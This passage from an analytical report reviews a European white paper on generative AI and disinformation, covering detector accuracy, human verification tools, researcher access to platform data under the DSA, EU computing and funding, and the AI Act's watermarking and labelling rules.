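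The claim of high precision closely follows a sentence in Vykopal and colleagues' conclusion, but their best detector had a macro precision of only 0.76. Macro precision is the average of how often a detector is right when it calls a text machine-made and how often it is right when it calls one human. Vykopal and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 machine-made articles and just 73 human ones, so a program that flagged every article would have been right 94% of the time. The low average must therefore come from the texts the detector labelled human, more than 40% of which were machine-made. They also chose each threshold using the test articles, and acknowledged that this gave the best performance possible in theory.

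Macko and colleagues wrote more bluntly that even the best detectors "can not be used to reliably detect" machine-generated texts. The white paper describes their benchmark at some length but leaves out this conclusion, which would have strengthened its argument against relying on detectors alone.

### Leaving the decision to a person

The white paper proposes using detectors to help human verifiers. Bontcheva and colleagues write that full automation of content verification is "neither possible nor desirable", because software handles context badly and truth is often complicated. They are referring to all verification, which includes more than AI detection. For example, before the EU elections of June 2024, vera.ai partners found that France's Rassemblement National was using unlabelled AI-generated pictures in its campaign. A detector could show that the pictures were synthetic, but not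 whether they misled anyone.

The white paper also cites research in which readers were only slightly better than chance at recognising machine-written text, so a verifier adds little by simply rereading it. Verifiers can add more by investigating who published an item, where it first appeared and whether other evidence agrees with it.

This work also makes the detector's result more reliable. If 5% of the images a newsroom tested were fake, only about 40% of the images DINO-multiGen flagged would be fake. If its journalists tested only images they already had good reason to doubt, and half of those were fake, about 93% of the flagged images would be fake. According to Teyssou and colleagues, media guidelines generally advise journalists to use detectors this way, as extra support for problems they have found by other means.

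Several of these tools are in the InVID-WeVerify plugin, a browser extension AFP and its partners have developed since 2017. One divides a video into scenes and extracts still frames, which the user can send to a reverse image search. Another reads text in pictures, such as slogans on protest banners, and identifies the language. vera.ai added the detector for AI-generated images shortly before the white paper appeared. New features go first to evaluators, then to registered testers and finally to the public, partly to limit the harm from false positives (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms*).

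Bontcheva and colleagues also recommend model cards, standard documents that state who built a detector, what data they trained it on, how well it performs and where it fails. They want a short version beside each result, since few journalists will read a technical document in the middle of an investigation. The white paper cites a survey in which 79% of European verification practitioners reported a "high" need for AI services with such trustworthy features. The survey does not show that explanations lead practitioners to better decisions.

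vera.ai's user tests suggest that good explanations are hard to write. In an early survey, 30 users of the image detector found it fairly useful but hard to understand, and some couldn't interpret the coloured bar that displayed the result. The developers replaced it with a gauge and clearer wording. The text detector had a more confusing fault. For one Russian website it gave an overall AI score of 0%, yet highlighted several sentences as suspicious, because it scored the sentences separately and didn't display that second score.

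The evaluators also disagreed about how much uncertainty to show. Journalists who tested the audio detector wanted a separate score for each segment and an honest account of its limits, and the project's design guidelines call for openness about error rates. AFP's team preferred a single overall score. It also advised the developers not to display the detector's theoretical false positive rate, because such figures discouraged people from using the tool. A better reason to remove the figure was that it didn't match the results on real recordings. But it should be replaced with a measured error rate, which the journalists had good reason to want.

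In the final survey, 72 users rated their trust in the plugin's results at 3.83 out of 5. Many of them already used the plugin regularly, so the figure probably overstates how much journalists in general would trust it. Their favourite feature by far was the extraction of still frames, which helps users find evidence but leaves them to judge it themselves. It scored 4.44, compared with 3.44 for the image detector and 3.22 for the video detector.

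In July 2025, after an attack on a café in Gaza, a photograph and two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood spread online, and some people claimed the scene was staged. The plugin's video detector flagged both videos as deepfakes, although nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's evaluators strongly advised the fact-checking editor not to use the results as proof.

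## What does it ask the EU and the platforms to do, and what has happened since?

Bontcheva and colleagues ask the EU for platform data, labelled training data, shared computing and longer joint funding, so that public researchers can build better detectors. The EU has since acted on data access and computing, though not quite in the form they wanted. It has also required AI companies to mark their systems' output, which is not among the paper's recommendations.

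### Access to platform data

Until 2023, researchers could follow the spread of false stories with data that Twitter, YouTube and Meta made available. Bontcheva and colleagues largely credit this access for the timely detection of influence campaigns in earlier elections. Then Twitter withdrew free access and other platforms tightened their rules. In June 2023 Bontcheva said it was "vital" for researchers to have access within six months. She and her colleagues doubted that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, would improve matters before the European elections of June 2024, and they were right. The DSA's rules on access to non-public data took effect in October 2025, more than a year after Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

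"Generative AI and Disinformation" asks for enough data to train detectors, and for researchers to be able to download the trained models and use them elsewhere. It objects to Meta's "clean room", a sealed system in which researchers can analyse posts but can't take them away. A clean room is adequate for counting how often a rumour appeared, but much less useful for building a detector for a browser extension, because the finished model has to run outside the system.

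The main objection is privacy. Posts can reveal people's health, religion or politics, and the people who wrote them never agreed to take part in research. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and that data went to a political consultancy. The white paper suggests anonymising data, but searching for the exact wording of a public post often leads back to its author. A downloaded model can also leak data. Bontcheva and colleagues point out that LLMs sometimes reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. A detector that outputs only a score is less risky than a model that writes text, so a reasonable compromise would be to train detectors inside the sealed system and check them for personal data before release.

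Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. They need approval as "vetted researchers" from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, for anything else. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For X, Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland. A platform can object if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets.

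Vetted researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, and the measures platforms take against them. Article 40 doesn't mention training AI models. A project to build a detector might qualify, since the permitted purposes include detecting risks, but the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment. The white paper asks for researchers to be allowed to take trained models away, but these rules give them no clear right to do so.

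In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing the same kind of access. But in October 2026 EU DisinfoLab reported that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch was still struggling with stalled requests, which it blamed on slow regulators and resistance from platforms. AlgorithmWatch wants regulators to put the most urgent requests first.

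The Commission has now designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to EU DisinfoLab, so Article 40 of the Digital Services Act should apply to its search service. This might eventually help with another complaint in the white paper, that outsiders know too little about how such systems come to give false answers.

### Labelled data in every language

Training most detectors requires examples that people have labelled as, say, true or false, human or machine-made. Platforms already have many such labels, because their moderators produce them when they remove content. Bontcheva and colleagues want the EU to pay researchers across Europe to build comparable datasets together. They also want money reserved for detection tools in every EU language. The datasets should cover different topics, periods, lengths and kinds of writing, so that detectors will work on material they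 weren't trained on.

Treating all 24 official languages equally may not be the best use of the money. Detectors often transfer well between related languages, as MULTITuDE showed, so it would be cheaper to build large training sets in a varied group of languages and a smaller test set in all 24. The test sets matter most for countries such as Bulgaria, where nobody can tell how well a detector works without one. Labelled data also goes out of date as generators change, so a single round of funding wouldn't be enough.

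The EU has spent money on language data since 2024, mostly for a different purpose. OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project that began in February 2025, is building open language models for all the official EU languages. Researchers could adapt these models into detectors, but they would still need labelled disinformation. AI4Trust came closer to what the white paper calls for, because fact-checkers fed their verdicts back into its system as labelled examples. But it covered only eight languages, and neither project is the ring-fenced fund that the white paper requested.

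### A CERN for AI

The white paper's "Big Ask", the shared computing facility, would narrow companies' lead in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models. The gap is widest in smaller countries, and Bontcheva and colleagues name Bulgaria and Romania.

CERN is an imperfect model because physicists share it to use a particle accelerator that no single country would build, whereas AI researchers can use computers in many places. Detection also needs less computing power than the comparison suggests. mDeBERTa, the best detector in MULTITuDE, is small enough to train on a single GPU. Researchers who want to train their own large models, or generate millions of fake images and videos to train on, need much more computing power. For text detectors, though, the shortage of suitable data is probably a greater obstacle than computing power.

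The EU has opted for a network of sites instead of a single one. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, including one in Bulgaria and one in Romania. The Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The white paper referred to "hundreds of powerful GPUs", so on hardware alone these plans go far beyond the request.

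Disinformation researchers can apply for time on these machines through EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which accepts proposals from scientists and EU-funded projects. They compete with applicants from every other field, and those who succeed receive a limited allocation. A major aim of the factories is to help start-ups and smaller companies. CERN, by contrast, has permanent staff and long-term contributions from its member states.

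RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is closer to the original idea. The Commission launched this pilot in November 2025 with €107 million to bring together computing power, data and researchers. It supports AI across the sciences, so a group working on deepfakes would have to compete with groups working on medicines or the climate. That is a fair way to allocate general research money, but it doesn't guarantee the steady supply of computing power that the white paper proposes.

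In the other, less expensive half of the Big Ask, Bontcheva and colleagues want open-source tools for collecting, cleaning and storing social media data, because each project now builds its own. Bontcheva wrote that all four projects behind the June 2023 conference had spent time building such tools for platforms such as Telegram, TikTok and YouTube. Shared tools would save money whatever happens to the computing plans. But somebody would have to repair them whenever a platform changed its site, and they would not give researchers permission to collect data.

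### Longer funding for joint work

EU research projects usually last three or four years, and groups bid against each other for the next grant. Bontcheva and colleagues, who would probably receive some of the money themselves, want a funding framework that supports longer collaboration across projects and borders, so that groups stop repeating each other's work.

The argument is strongest for maintenance. Akis Papadopoulos, a researcher on AI4Media, said in the European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation* that the team "had to continuously update our models to detect newly generated images". If a grant ends after three years, the detector goes out of date just as people start to depend on it. A fact-checker may not notice, because an outdated detector still produces a score.

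The argument against competition is weaker. Rival groups have a reason to find faults in each other's detectors, while a single permanent consortium could end up testing its own work. The most informative test of vera.ai's image detectors came from Viginum, which was not part of the project. A sensible arrangement would fund the long-term upkeep of successful tools, keep competitive grants for new methods and pay outsiders for regular tests. The white paper's section on audio also suggests licensing detectors to commercial users alongside public funding. Licence fees could cover some of the upkeep, though small newsrooms might not be able to pay them.

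The old pattern has largely continued. The white paper introduces AI-CODE, then a new EU project to build training tools for media professionals. The European Democracy Shield, a plan the Commission presented in November 2025, offers more lasting structures, including a European Centre for Democratic Resilience and a network of fact-checkers. These may improve coordination, but the plan is mainly about protecting elections and public debate, and a coordination centre doesn't keep detectors up to date. National governments have also started their own centres. In October 2026, EU DisinfoLab listed new or planned ones in Poland, Austria and Britain. More separate bodies could easily repeat the duplication that the white paper criticises.

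### The missing request: marking AI content

The white paper's next steps do not include watermarks, although Bontcheva had suggested them in 2023. The omission is surprising because EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, including a duty to mark AI-generated content. Marking would also put part of the cost on the companies that build the generators, while the paper's other requests depend largely on public money.

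There are three main methods:

- **A watermark** is a hidden pattern in the content itself. An image generator can alter many pixels by amounts too small to see, and matching software can then find the pattern.
- **A signed provenance record** is information attached to a file about which camera or program made it and how people have edited it. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. The best-known standard is C2PA.
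- **A visible label** tells the viewer directly that AI made or altered the content.

Provenance records can also help authenticate real photographs, so they are a possible answer to the liar's dividend. But they are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy them. Watermarks are more likely to survive copying, though heavy editing can damage them. A study for the European Commission (2026) found trade-offs between effectiveness, privacy and cost among these techniques.

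Text has no pixels, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Human writing should use words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* compares the test to tossing a coin that may be loaded, which a long run of tosses can prove but a single toss can't. Suppose the watermark raises the rate to 65%. A 200-word passage would then have about 130 words from the favoured half, and chance alone would produce at least that many less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-word passage would have about 13, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time.

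### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A private individual who shares a deepfake for personal reasons isn't a deployer, so the disclosure duties don't cover many of the people who spread disinformation.

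These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The Irish law firm William Fry noted that this four-month extension did not cover the other transparency duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the package as largely cosmetic changes that gave Brussels more time.

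Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Souverain (2025) argued in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that it is hard to turn such standards into measurable tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva helped to draft, is meant to make them more concrete. According to the code, companies that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply. The code also offers an optional EU icon for visible labels, and the Commission's AI Office will review it at least every two years.

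Bontcheva defended text watermarks in August 2026, after critics complained that they would make AI writing worse. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), she replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that after discussions with the main providers the threshold was 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A test of almost 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot supports her on quality. CEPA, a think tank, reports that users rated the watermarked responses as highly as the others. But most social media posts are shorter than 150 words. If texts below the threshold go unmarked, watermarks will be missing from the posts that are hardest for ordinary detectors to identify.

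### Do marks and labels work?

A watermark is useful only if people can check for it. Providers must offer the public free detection tools, but in September EU DisinfoLab cited an investigation that found only some did. OpenAI had public tools for its images and audio by October, but according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it gave researchers first access to its text detector. On 2 December, Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reported that companies were still struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools.

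Even a correct result can mislead. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic warned that its detector may flag text that its model Claude only proofread or translated, and may miss text that is short or heavily rewritten. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that a proofread email carries a mark, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. The program that selects each word adds the watermark, so a propagandist who runs an open model on their own computer can easily switch the watermark off. Watermarks will therefore catch careless users more often than determined ones, and text without one may still be AI-generated.

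Labels affect readers, but not always in the intended way. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, cited by Uuk, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on nearly 5,000 American and British participants. An "AI-generated" label made people less likely to believe or want to share a headline, whether it was true or false. A "false" label had about three times the effect.

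An AI label tells people how content was made, but many take it as a warning about accuracy. About 85% of the fact-checks that EDMO's network published in September 2026 did not involve AI content, so even a perfect labelling system would have left most of those claims unmarked. The label would be a useful shortcut for judging accuracy if most AI content were false and most false content came from AI.
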